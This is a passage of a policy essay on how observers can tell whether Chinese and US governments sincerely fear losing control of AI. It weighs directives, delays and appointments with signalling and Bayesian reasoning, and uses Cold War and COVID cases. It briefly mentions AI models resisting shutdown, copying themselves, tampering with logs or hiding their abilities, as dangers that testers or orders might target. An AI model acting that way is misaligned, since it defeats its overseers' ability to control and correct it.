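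The power shift problem appears in the table as a large *B*. A government that is only pretending to be afraid will accept a three-year delay if it expects to gain 120 from being believed. In that case, accepting a six-month delay, which would have been convincing in the starting case, is no evidence that its fear is real.

A rival has some influence over this, because it partly decides what a delay will earn. When *B* falls from 12 to 3, a two-month delay is enough to distinguish the governments, but the less generous rival also gets shorter delays. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* makes the same point about cooperation in general. In its model, the more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason a hostile state has to imitate a cooperative one.

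### Why a missing delay proves little

In the model, *s* is a fixed number, but the safety a government gains from a delay depends on what its rival does. If the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, *s* may be close to zero, and then a government that is afraid behaves the same way as one that is pretending.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that leaders could be terrified of an AI catastrophe and still not delay deployment. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe would ruin both players, whichever of them caused it. Because the catastrophe harms a player equally whether it moves first or second, the harm cancels out when the player compares the two options. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow the race, and players deploy even when they expect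 a net loss.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in a preprint that models two states, each of which can race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which a state may consider far worse than losing to its rival. Each state has two thresholds for how bad it fears catastrophe would be. Above the first, it will pause if its rival also pauses. Above the second, it will pause even if its rival races. Between the thresholds, the states can be in what the preprint's authors call a world of trust, where both would rather pause together than race together, but each races if it expects the other to.

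The disagreement with Tan is about whether a state can reduce the danger by stopping alone, and whether losing the race would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. An outside observer rarely knows whether a government sees the situation as Tan does.

A country's position in the race matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. At low levels of risk the companies race, and at high levels only a slower pace is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition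 between the United States and China.

Under the slower pattern, only the leader holds back. A company that is behind keeps working at full speed until it catches up, because the danger comes from the most advanced system and a pause by the follower would not reduce it. So if China trails the United States, a lack of delay in China is weaker evidence against real fear than a lack of delay in the United States. This assumes that only the most advanced systems are dangerous. A trailing laboratory with poor safeguards could lose control of a less capable system, and a Chinese government that worried about this would have reason to slow its own companies.

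Secrecy makes restraint even harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government that fears losing control of AI might therefore keep racing if it can't see inside its rival's laboratories.

When a government delays its companies without expecting anyone to notice, *B* is zero. A government feigning fear then has no reason to delay, and a fearful one delays only if *s* is above *c*, meaning that it values the added safety more than everything it gives up. Such a delay is a pure index, but it is also a demanding test, because a government with real but moderate fear will fail it. The model also doesn't show why a government values a delay. The minister who ordered a pause because an AI system talked too freely about politics would have a high *s* too.

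### Three explanations for the same act

Yoder illustrates the general difficulty using China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want natural resources, regional military power, control over maritime trade, or territory it regards as part of its national identity. Some of these aims threaten important American interests, while others barely affect them. An American observer has to work out both what China wants and how much it cares about each issue, which Yoder compares to solving an equation with two unknowns. A state with hostile aims has every reason to stop observers from working this out.

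Evidence about fear of AI has at least three explanations that an observer should keep apart:

- The government fears losing control of AI.
- It fears for its political control, or fears that people will misuse AI. In China this might mean chatbots that spread banned opinions. In the United States it might mean criminals or foreign spies with a model that is good at hacking.
- It is pretending, for some gain.

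A government can have more than one of these motives, so the list is best read as three candidates for the main one. An observer who considers only real fear and pretence will take every sign of sincerity as evidence that the government fears losing control, even when it sincerely fears something else.

The likelihood ratio weighs evidence between two explanations by comparing how probable the evidence is under each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer gives the three explanations starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, then learns that the government held back a national champion's model for six months. He judges that the chance of this was 0.6 if the government feared losing control of AI, 0.6 if it feared for its political control or feared misuse, and 0.1 if it was pretending. He updates by multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance, then dividing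 each result by their total, 0.45.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Fear for political control or of misuse | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Pretence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The delay nearly rules out pretence, because it was six times as probable if the government had either fear as it was if the government was pretending. Yet the probability that the government fears losing control rises only from 0.30 to 0.40. The delay was equally probable under either fear, so the odds between them remain three to four. The delay is therefore strong evidence that the government is sincere, but the government is still more likely to be worried about something other than losing control.

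To tell the two fears apart, the observer needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose he next learns of an internal order to test whether the delayed model resists being shut down. He might put the chance of such an order at 0.5 if officials feared losing control of AI, at 0.1 if they feared misuse or feared for their political control, and at 0.05 if they were pretending. The probabilities of these three explanations then become about 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01. The order may have cost almost nothing, but it is more useful evidence than the expensive delay because censors and spy-catchers have little reason to care whether a model resists shutdown.

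The same arithmetic applies when a government does not delay its companies. Suppose that during a race only one fearful government in five would delay them, and one that was pretending never would. An observer who began with even odds between fear and pretence and saw no delay would lower the probability of fear only from 0.50 to 0.44.

An observer has to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each explanation of a government's behaviour, and honest observers will disagree about these estimates. Writing the numbers down at least shows where they disagree. Two analysts who differ over whether China fears losing control of AI may find that they agree on how likely a government that was only pretending would be to act this way, and differ only over how often the Party would delay a model for the sake of censorship.

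### Evidence with a common cause

An observer who finds several indicators can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the indicators are independent under each explanation. For example, assuming the government is pretending, learning of one indicator would not make the next more probable.

Suppose the observer finds a secret order, a promotion, a reserve of safety compute and a delay, each of which, taken alone, is six times as probable under fear of losing control as under pretence. If the four were independent, together they would favour fear by 1,296 to 1. But all four might have come from one decision by one leader, and a leader who wanted to pretend convincingly would probably have arranged them all. Once the observer has seen the order, the chance of each further item might be 0.95 under fear and 0.90 under pretence. Each of the other three then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06,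 so the four together favour fear by about 7 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 for the order alone.

A campaign to make AI models politically obedient could also produce an order, a promotion, more testing and a delay, without any deception. An observer who treated these as four separate pieces of evidence that the government fears losing control would be counting one censorship campaign four times. In Washington, one alarming demonstration of a model's hacking skills could lead several agencies to act in the same week out of worry about misuse rather than loss of control.

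The observer should ask how probable each new piece of evidence was, given everything already known. Evidence from agencies that don't take orders from one another is stronger than evidence from a single chain of command, and a purchase of testing equipment is stronger evidence if it predates the leader's first speech on the subject. The same applies to reporting. If a second newspaper found an unnamed US official to vouch for Chen Yixin's essay, its story would add almost nothing to the Los Angeles Times report unless the official was a different person with a different source.

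## Internal directives: orders a government did not mean outsiders to read

A government can lie to foreigners without disrupting its own officials' work, but if it lies in an order to those officials, they will act on the lie. An intelligence service that told its stations to look for a danger its leaders did not believe in would waste its officers' time and then have to deal with whatever they reported. This is the main reason to treat a secret order as a strong index, even when it took almost no effort to write.

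Internal orders can still give a false picture of what a government fears. Even a sincere order shows only what its authors believed, and the officials who receive it may think it foolish. A ministry may exaggerate a danger to get staff and money from its own leaders, and the order then misleads those leaders as well as foreign readers. A government that expects a leak can also write an order for foreigners to read.

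### What makes an order informative

An outsider can learn more from an order that names the people who must act, because their superiors can later ask them what they did. A deadline shows how soon the government expects trouble. Officials who think they might lose control of AI in ten years can commission a study, while those who think it could happen next year need working procedures. An order that assigns staff, money and processors was probably approved despite objections, because those resources have to come out of somebody's budget. Penalties suggest that the government intends to check compliance. Secrecy makes it less likely that officials wrote the order for foreigners to read, though governments also classify a great deal out of habit.

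The order also has to address the danger of losing control of AI. Even an urgent, secret and well-funded order to keep foreign hackers out of AI laboratories is almost no evidence that a government fears this danger.

Outsiders may get hold of an order through a leak, a defector, interception or declassification. A leaker chooses which documents to pass on, usually to make a point. A defector can explain what the words meant inside the organisation, but may want to please his new hosts. An intercepted order comes without explanation and may be only a fragment. Declassification gives the fullest record, but often decades later.

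### What Moscow ordered

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders said that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. They had reason to say so whether or not they believed it, because NATO was about to put new American missiles in Western Europe and large crowds were protesting the plan. In early 1984, President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their "huffing and puffing" was propaganda. The question appears in talking points published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that gets secret documents released.

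Moscow had plausible reasons to fear the new Pershing II missiles. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015, reports that new radars and satellites had given Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut the warning time to about 8 minutes. The missiles could not have reached Moscow from their planned bases in West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 km instead of the true 1,800, so the fear could have been sincere even though it rested on a mistake.

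In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced an intelligence effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. It became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a secret speech in which Andropov told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's military preparations.

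The most detailed instructions are in a top secret telegram that KGB headquarters sent to its London station in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, published it in 1991 with the historian Christopher Andrew. According to Unredacted (2014), the Archive's blog, headquarters addressed each station chief by name, marked the directive "strictly personal" and told him to keep it in a special file. The telegram set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to identify likely shelters and evacuation sites, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, as well as the heads of churches and banks.

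This directive meets the criteria above. It named the recipients, gave them specific tasks and kept the matter from outsiders. East German files show that the KGB also backed it with 300 new posts to transmit and evaluate the reports. Its weakness as evidence is that Gordievsky and Andrew reproduced only the first page of the telegram and gave the rest in English translation, so readers at first had to trust them for most of it. KGB annual reports and documents from Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria later supported Gordievsky's account.

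In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Moscow put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American intelligence did not learn how far the alert had gone until two weeks after the exercise ended.

### How Washington judged the fear

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (May 1984), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. It judged that the Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policies and stir up pressure for peace.

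The agencies based their judgment on the absence of signs of alarm. They saw no combat readiness across the whole Soviet force and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages, and Moscow responded with restraint when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March. In the estimate, they accepted that Soviet leaders were worried about the American arms build-up in the longer term and disputed only that those leaders expected an attack soon.

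The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that, by 1984 at the latest, the United States knew that KGB and Czechoslovak stations had orders to look for American war preparations. The estimate attributed such evidence to the propaganda, which it said had "reverberated in Soviet security bureaucracies".

That explanation was plausible. If leaders keep telling the public that an attack may come, an intelligence chief might order his stations to watch for one without asking whether the leaders mean it. The order would then be evidence about him rather than them. In 1984 the analysts could not tell who had decided on RYaN, and they listed how the Kremlin made policy among their main uncertainties. Four years later, with better sources, the agencies concluded that RYaN had resulted from high-level political concern and was not solely the intelligence service's idea.

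William Casey, the director of central intelligence, used a different test in a June 1984 memorandum to Reagan. He wanted to separate bluster from acts that required large sacrifices. The Soviet army had stopped helping with the harvest, called up more reservists and kept soldiers on active duty for longer, while tractor plants had switched to making tanks. Casey thought the burdens of such measures, including discontent among consumers and troops, added "a dimension of genuineness" to what Moscow was saying.

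Reagan called the events in the memorandum "really scary". Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, was less convinced. He knew the idea of an American first strike was preposterous, so he found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear one. He also wondered why, if the fear was real, they had not raised it through diplomats.

McFarlane's first doubt depends on Soviet leaders having known what he knew. In his second, he overlooks a June 1983 meeting between Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, and Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow. According to American notes published by the National Security Archive, Andropov warned four times of nuclear war through miscalculation, and Harriman left thinking the worry was real. But a leader can fear war through miscalculation without believing that the other side is planning an attack.

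Some American officials suspected that Moscow had meant its secret directives to leak. According to a further estimate in July 1985, this was very doubtful, and Moscow was unlikely to have relied on its officers to reveal the orders by word of mouth, because it could not have controlled what they disclosed or when.

### The 1990 review

The president's intelligence advisory board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the agencies had given too little weight to the possibility that the fear was real, and that their assessments to the president had therefore understated the danger.

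The Board also objected to how the agencies had reasoned from missing evidence. The 1984 estimate argued that Moscow had put only selected air units on alert and so could not have expected an attack, but it did not specify what defensive steps Moscow would have taken if it had. The United States had not seen a full Soviet alert since the Second World War, so it had little basis for comparison. Some intelligence officials told the Board that the Soviet military might have been improving its readiness carefully to avoid raising tensions. Analysts had also assumed that units they had no information about were not on alert.

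The most critical flaw, in the Board's view, was that the agencies had settled on one conclusion without comparing the risks of the alternatives. It wanted analysts to set out every major explanation in full, and suggested three:

- Soviet leaders were using propaganda and deception to slow the American build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
- A power struggle, or the need to excuse a poor economy, made it useful for them to exaggerate the American threat.
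- They really believed that the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

Analysts would then rate each explanation separately on how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1984 put the chance of real fear at only 20%. If wrongly dismissing a real fear would do 100 units of harm and wrongly believing in a false one would do 10, dismissal would do 20 units of harm on average and belief only 8. He should then advise commanders to be careful with exercises, even though he thinks the fear is probably feigned. The Board thought the risks in 1984 were lopsided in this way, because wrongly believing that Soviet leaders were afraid was unlikely to increase the risk of war.

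With AI the risks may be more even. A country that wrongly believes its rival's fear might give up its lead. If the harm from that is 50 units instead of 10, believing the fear does 40 units of harm on average, and the analyst should dismiss it. Whether to believe the fear depends on what the country would do as a result. A telephone line for AI incidents costs so little that it may be worth having even if the rival is probably pretending, while a long pause in development would require much more confidence.

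### How strong was the Soviet fear?

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that the 1983 war scare is largely a myth. He mainly disputes the popular story that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer 83 for the start of a real attack and considered striking first.

Miles disputes the part of that story in which RYaN raised the alarm. He says that in November 1983 it was still a research project, meant to find out whether computers could help analyse intelligence about the West. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and until early 1985 its documents regularly called RYaN a "problem" to solve, not an operation. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made.

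The services were still arguing about what to look for. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* dates from 1984, a year after the exercise. According to Miles, the KGB was interested in signs such as unusually full car parks around the White House, museums closing to evacuate their artefacts, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The services settled on a final list of 292 items only in 1986.

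Miles also points out that none of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out links RYaN to Able Archer. The link depends on Gordievsky's memory of telegrams he said he saw on 8 or 9 November. Soviet officials who would have had to respond to the exercise do not mention it in their memoirs.

The strongest evidence against the idea that the Kremlin was terrified is a private conversation from July 1981, two months after the announcement of RYaN. Andropov told Erich Mielke, the head of the East German secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to get their way without fighting.

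Miles accepts that RYaN grew out of real security concerns. By February 1983 it was also more than a research project, because stations abroad had their instructions. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents showing that concern about the risk of war in the autumn of 1983 reached the Politburo and the General Staff. The Board was cautious about Able Archer itself and conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. Most of this evidence is consistent with Soviet leaders being seriously worried about an American first strike in the coming years but not expecting one during Able Archer.

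Andropov's remark to Mielke is also compatible with his order to the KGB, because a government can order a watch for something it thinks very unlikely. If a surprise attack would do a million times as much damage as the watch costs, and the watch has a one in ten chance of preventing that damage, then the watch is worth ordering when leaders put the chance of an attack above 1 in 100,000. RYaN therefore shows that someone in authority took the danger seriously enough to look for it, but it is very weak evidence of how likely they thought an attack was.

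A more expensive order is stronger evidence of fear. If a precaution had the same chance of preventing the damage as the watch but cost a thousand times as much, leaders would need to put the chance of an attack above 1 in 100 to justify it. If Casey was right about why the army stopped helping with the harvest, that decision is better evidence of a strong fear than the questions about blood banks.

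An order to look for a danger can also increase the fear that prompted it. Gordievsky described how Moscow requested reports from the London station because it was worried, and how those reports then reinforced its worries. By August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, was telling his East German colleague Markus Wolf that the indicators had to become more precise. Unredacted takes this as a sign that both men were worried about false warnings. Wolf privately thought the exercise was a waste of time but carried out the orders, so an analyst who watched only his officers would have overestimated his fear.

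A government that told its AI laboratories to report every sign of a model escaping control would probably start a similar cycle. It would receive more reports, and its next order would look more urgent. That second order might be sincere, but it would be weaker evidence that the government had a separate reason to worry, because the first order had prompted the extra reports.

### The January 2020 teleconference

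Soviet leaders in the war scare were at least as alarmed in public as in private, whereas Chinese leaders were more alarmed in private about the new coronavirus. In April 2020 the Associated Press reported on internal documents about a confidential teleconference held on 14 January. In it Ma Xiaowei, the head of China's National Health Commission, told provincial health officials that the situation was the most severe challenge since the SARS epidemic of 2003. According to a memo from the meeting, he was passing on instructions from Xi Jinping and other leaders.

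The commission then sent provincial officials 63 pages of instructions, marked as internal and not for public disclosure. Hospitals were to open fever clinics, and staff were to wear protective gear. The next day, a senior disease-control official said publicly that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. Xi did not speak publicly about the outbreak until 20 January.

This order scores well on most of the criteria. The government wrote it for officials who had to act at once, gave them practical tasks and tried to keep the text from the public. An anonymous source in the medical field supplied the documents, and the Associated Press confirmed the contents with two other people who knew about the teleconference. The tasks also fit the danger closely, because a government worried only about rumours would have had little use for fever clinics.

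A foreign analyst who relied on the public statements that week would have underestimated the government's alarm. The same could happen after an AI accident in a Chinese laboratory. An American administration that had just promised voters its companies were safe would have a similar reason to keep quiet. A government can talk freely about loss of control as a future danger, or as a danger in someone else's laboratories, but it has more to lose by admitting that it has happened at home.

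### Orders about AI

The best-known Chinese documents on loss of control are public, including the safety frameworks, Chen Yixin's essay and the *Qiushi* article. Some other published texts are closer to orders. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in February 2025 a revised national emergency plan included AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. These texts give officials instructions as well as informing the public, so they are somewhat better evidence than a speech. But they give little detail about which danger is meant. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and an AI emergency could be a runaway model, a cyberattack or a flood of fake videos.

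The May 2026 guidelines for AI agents are more specific. They tell developers to catch misbehaving agents and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to NDTV. These precautions are as sensible for a government that wants to stop agents from deleting customers' files as for one that fears losing control. China's standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but allowing a test is much weaker evidence of that fear than ordering one.

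None of these is an internal order to act against loss of control. The US official who told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's essay reflected private thinking in Xi's government described beliefs, not a directive. If he had seen an order, its wording and list of recipients would be far more useful to an outside observer than his summary.

The closest American example is the National Security Memorandum on AI that President Biden signed in October 2024. Most of it is public, but it has a classified annex. The public part meets several of the criteria, since it assigns tasks to particular agencies and sets deadlines for many of them. For example, it gave the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Most of the dangers it listed were forms of misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological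 and chemical weapons. But it also listed the possibility that models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could.

Those last two items are relevant to loss of control, and a government that cared only about misuse would have had less reason to include them. But the tests depended on the companies' cooperation, and the memorandum set no penalty for refusing. The memorandum is also evidence about Biden's administration, which left office three months later, not about Trump's.

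Secrecy alone is not a reason to give the annex more weight. According to the memorandum, the annex covers sensitive national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, which sounds like concern about rivals. A Chinese analyst who stole the annex might learn nothing about whether Americans feared losing control, unless it contained a passage about the behaviour of America's own models.

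The main American step of 2026 that the Los Angeles Times reports is the administration's support for a loose federal framework on releasing the most advanced AI systems. It adds that China already has a similar process. Such a framework is hard to reconcile with Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax", and it deserves more weight than his posts because officials have to apply it. The instructions given to testers would reveal even more, including whether the tests cover only hacking skills and weapons knowledge or also look for models that hide their abilities or resist shutdown.

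| Document | Public? | Who has to act | Danger it names | Strength as evidence of fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emergency plan, 2025 | Yes | Officials at several levels | AI risks in general | Weak |
| Chinese guidelines for AI agents, 2026 | Yes | Developers | Data poisoning, software flaws, "operational loss of control" | Weak |
| US memorandum, 2024, public part | Yes | Particular agencies, many with deadlines | Mostly misuse, with two items on autonomy | Weak to moderate, for the Biden administration only |
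| US memorandum, 2024, annex | No | Secret | Adversaries' use of AI, among other issues | Unknown |
| US release framework, 2026 | In outline | Officials and developers of the most advanced systems | Depends on what testers have to check | Weak until the testing instructions are known |

### What a convincing order would say

A hypothetical leaked order from a Chinese ministry gives the directors of five named laboratories sixty days to show, with two ministry engineers present, that they can stop a training run from outside the building. The directors must report within six hours if a model copies itself or tampers with its logs. The ministry pays for the equipment, and a director who hides an incident loses his post. Such an order would be convincing evidence that the government fears losing control of AI, and a similar American order would be equally convincing.

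A censor or a spy-catcher would have little reason to write this, but it is still largely an order to watch and prepare. As with RYaN, it would show that the ministry took loss of control seriously, but not how likely officials thought it was. An order to halt any training run that failed the test would reveal much more about that, because the laboratories would lose time and perhaps fall behind competitors.

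A real order of this kind should also leave other records, such as directors' requests for more time, engineers' complaints about the new equipment, and minutes of meetings. A year of such correspondence is much harder to forge than one convincing page. Historians learned about the KGB's 300 RYaN posts from East German records of meetings with the KGB.

These traces may take a long time to appear. The February 1983 telegram was published eight years later, and the East German records took about thirty. An order on AI from 2026 could stay hidden for as long, so its absence from the public record is only weak evidence that nobody wrote it. The evidence is slightly stronger for the United States, where leaks are more common. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that each government has issued such an order. He thinks an American order would have a one in three chance of leaking within a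 year, and a Chinese order one in twenty. If neither has leaked after a year, he should lower his probability of an American order from 50% to 40%, and of a Chinese order from 50% to about 49%.

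## Personnel decisions: who is appointed, promoted, removed and sent to talks

Foreigners usually learn the name of a new minister within hours, while a secret order may stay hidden for decades. It is harder to work out why the leader chose that person, since leaders rarely give all their reasons.

Appointments can still be indices because they hand over power. Suppose a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI wants to look as if it does, so it puts someone who sincerely believes in the danger in charge of approving new models. She doesn't know that her job is for show, so she may refuse to approve a model the leadership wants if its test results worry her. The government must then accept the delay, overrule her or dismiss her, and if she explains her reasons in public, she will damage the pretence more than an ordinary critic could. A government that shared her fear would mostly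 welcome the same behaviour.

This drawback disappears if the post has no authority, no staff and no access to the leader. The chair of an advisory committee can make worried speeches for years without delaying anything. A government feigning fear would probably prefer to give such a post to somebody famous, because foreigners would recognise the name and might not check what powers the post carries. Appointing an obscure engineer who can halt a training run is better evidence of fear than appointing a celebrated scientist who can only write to the minister.

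Patell and Guest consider appointments as a way for the United States to demonstrate restraint, for example by choosing military and political leaders with a record of using force sparingly. They think this might be a weak signal on its own, because foreign audiences and even the people making the appointments may not be able to tell what a candidate is really committed to. They suggest it might matter most for the officials who oversee the Pentagon's most secret programmes. The equivalent posts for AI are those closest to unreleased models.

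### Litvinov and Molotov, May 1939

On 3 May 1939 Stalin dismissed Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister since 1930, and gave the post to Vyacheslav Molotov, who was already head of the government. Litvinov was the best-known advocate of collective security, the policy of resisting Nazi Germany together with Britain and France. About two weeks before his dismissal, he had proposed an alliance to both countries. He was also Jewish. The secret police arrested some of his aides. On 23 August Molotov signed a non-aggression pact with Germany.

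The Germans noticed Litvinov's dismissal at once. Within days Georgi Astakhov, a Soviet diplomat in Berlin, was trying to find out whether it would affect Germany's attitude. Hitler summoned Gustav Hilger, a diplomat at the German embassy in Moscow, and asked why Stalin had dismissed Litvinov. Hilger answered that Litvinov had pressed for an understanding with Britain and France. In August Hitler told his generals that the dismissal had been decisive.

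The British government had more trouble interpreting it. Soviet diplomats said that policy had not changed, and Molotov went on negotiating with Britain and France until August, though he was harder to deal with. Stalin might have been turning towards Germany, retreating into isolation or putting a tougher man in charge of the same talks.

Historians disagree about why Stalin dismissed Litvinov. Geoffrey Roberts argued in 1992 that Stalin had not yet chosen Germany and wanted someone he trusted to take over the alliance negotiations. Albert Resis replied in 2000 that the dismissal did signal the coming pact with Germany. Stalin told Soviet ambassadors that Litvinov had been disloyal to the government, which Molotov headed. This may have been a pretext, but Litvinov and Molotov were rivals.

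The dismissal was good evidence that Stalin no longer felt tied to Litvinov's policy and wanted his closest colleague to run foreign affairs, but much weaker evidence of what he would do next. If Britain and France had accepted Soviet terms in July, historians might now cite Molotov's appointment as proof that Stalin was serious about the alliance. The German reading proved right partly because Germany offered Stalin a deal.

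If Beijing or Washington removed a prominent official who feared losing control of AI, the removal would show a foreign analyst that the leadership could do without her, but not why. The leadership might have stopped believing in the danger, she might have quarrelled with a more powerful colleague, or her job might be about to go to somebody stricter.

### A checklist for AI posts

| Question about the post | Stronger evidence of fear | Weaker evidence |
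|---|---|---|
| Can the holder stop a release? | She can block a national champion's model, and has done so | She can publish recommendations |
| Does she have access to models? | Her staff test unreleased models and read their activity logs | Developers choose what to show her |
| What is the budget? | It pays for specialists and equipment over several years | A one-off grant, with staff on loan |
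| What is her rank? | She reports to the leader, who has acted on her advice | She reports to a ministry that promotes the industry |
| What is her technical background? | She or her deputies can tell a good test from a bad one | They need the developers to interpret the results |
| What happens to officials who raise alarms? | They keep their jobs, even after a false alarm | They lose their jobs, or learn to keep quiet |

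An appointee's power to stop a release deserves the most weight, because a government feigning fear would give up the most by granting it. Technical background deserves less weight than one might expect, because a government that only wanted stronger AI would also hire excellent engineers.

Officials who fear a danger may still punish people who make it public. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. That April the US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of an aircraft carrier after his plea for help with an outbreak on board reached the press. Neither case shows that the government was unafraid of the virus. How officials treat warnings sent privately up the chain of command would be a better test, though outsiders seldom hear about those.

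### American posts

In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department, named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, and in 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at perhaps 10 to 20%. A government worried only about hackers would have had little reason to choose him over a cybersecurity specialist. But the post carried little power. The institute started with about $10 million, and it saw unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show them. Neither Christiano nor the institute's director, the former White House economic adviser Elizabeth Kelly, could stop a release.

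Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The department also gave it the job of assessing foreign systems, and in September the centre published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

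The centre therefore kept enough testers to do serious work. Judging whether the administration feared losing control of AI requires knowing which testers stayed. If the people who studied deceptive or uncontrollable models stayed and kept their access, the new name meant little. If the centre replaced them with specialists in hacking and weapons, the administration had narrowed the range of dangers it was looking for.

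Jay Clayton's appointment was at a much higher level than Christiano's. On 4 October 2026 Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but he announced no power to block a model. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the group will review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements under existing authorities. Its report is due within 120 days, by early February 2027.

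Clayton is not a specialist either. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and federal prosecution, with some work on cybersecurity. But he has policed a fast-growing industry. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, he created a cyber unit in 2017, and the agency brought 57 cases over digital assets during his tenure, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. The Hungarian newspaper also reports that he later sat on the board of Apollo, an investment company that has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure.

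Clayton's stated fear is of coming second. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him at greater length, saying that falling behind would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the country address them. He has also rejected a halt to development. Someone who feared losing control of AI could hold these views, but a government worried about Chinese hackers would be almost as likely to appoint him as one that feared losing control.

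The change of AI czar suggests that the administration's view of AI has changed. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who also handled cryptocurrency policy, and the new one runs the intelligence agencies. The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. None of them made his name in research on keeping AI under control. Kupor's office could help the force hire people who did, and a foreign analyst would learn more from those hires than from the choice of the four leaders.

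### Chinese posts

China's nearest counterpart to the American institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, not a regulator. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance. Yao has signed international statements warning of catastrophic loss of control.

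Few bodies can match the association's technical standing, but it can't stop a release. Part of its purpose is to represent China in discussions abroad, and a government feigning concern would want its most famous experts who believe in the danger to do that. Not all experts in such roles share the worry. Gao Wen, who also advises the government, told the Hong Kong forum that fears should not restrict development.

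The Cyberspace Administration of China can stop a release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The same regulator guided the safety frameworks that describe AI escaping control, so it has the best claim to lead on the subject. But it is also the office of a Party commission that supervises the internet, and its reviewers spend much of their effort checking whether a model's answers break political rules. The registration rules exempt models that a company develops and uses only internally, even though a laboratory could lose control of a model long before releasing it.

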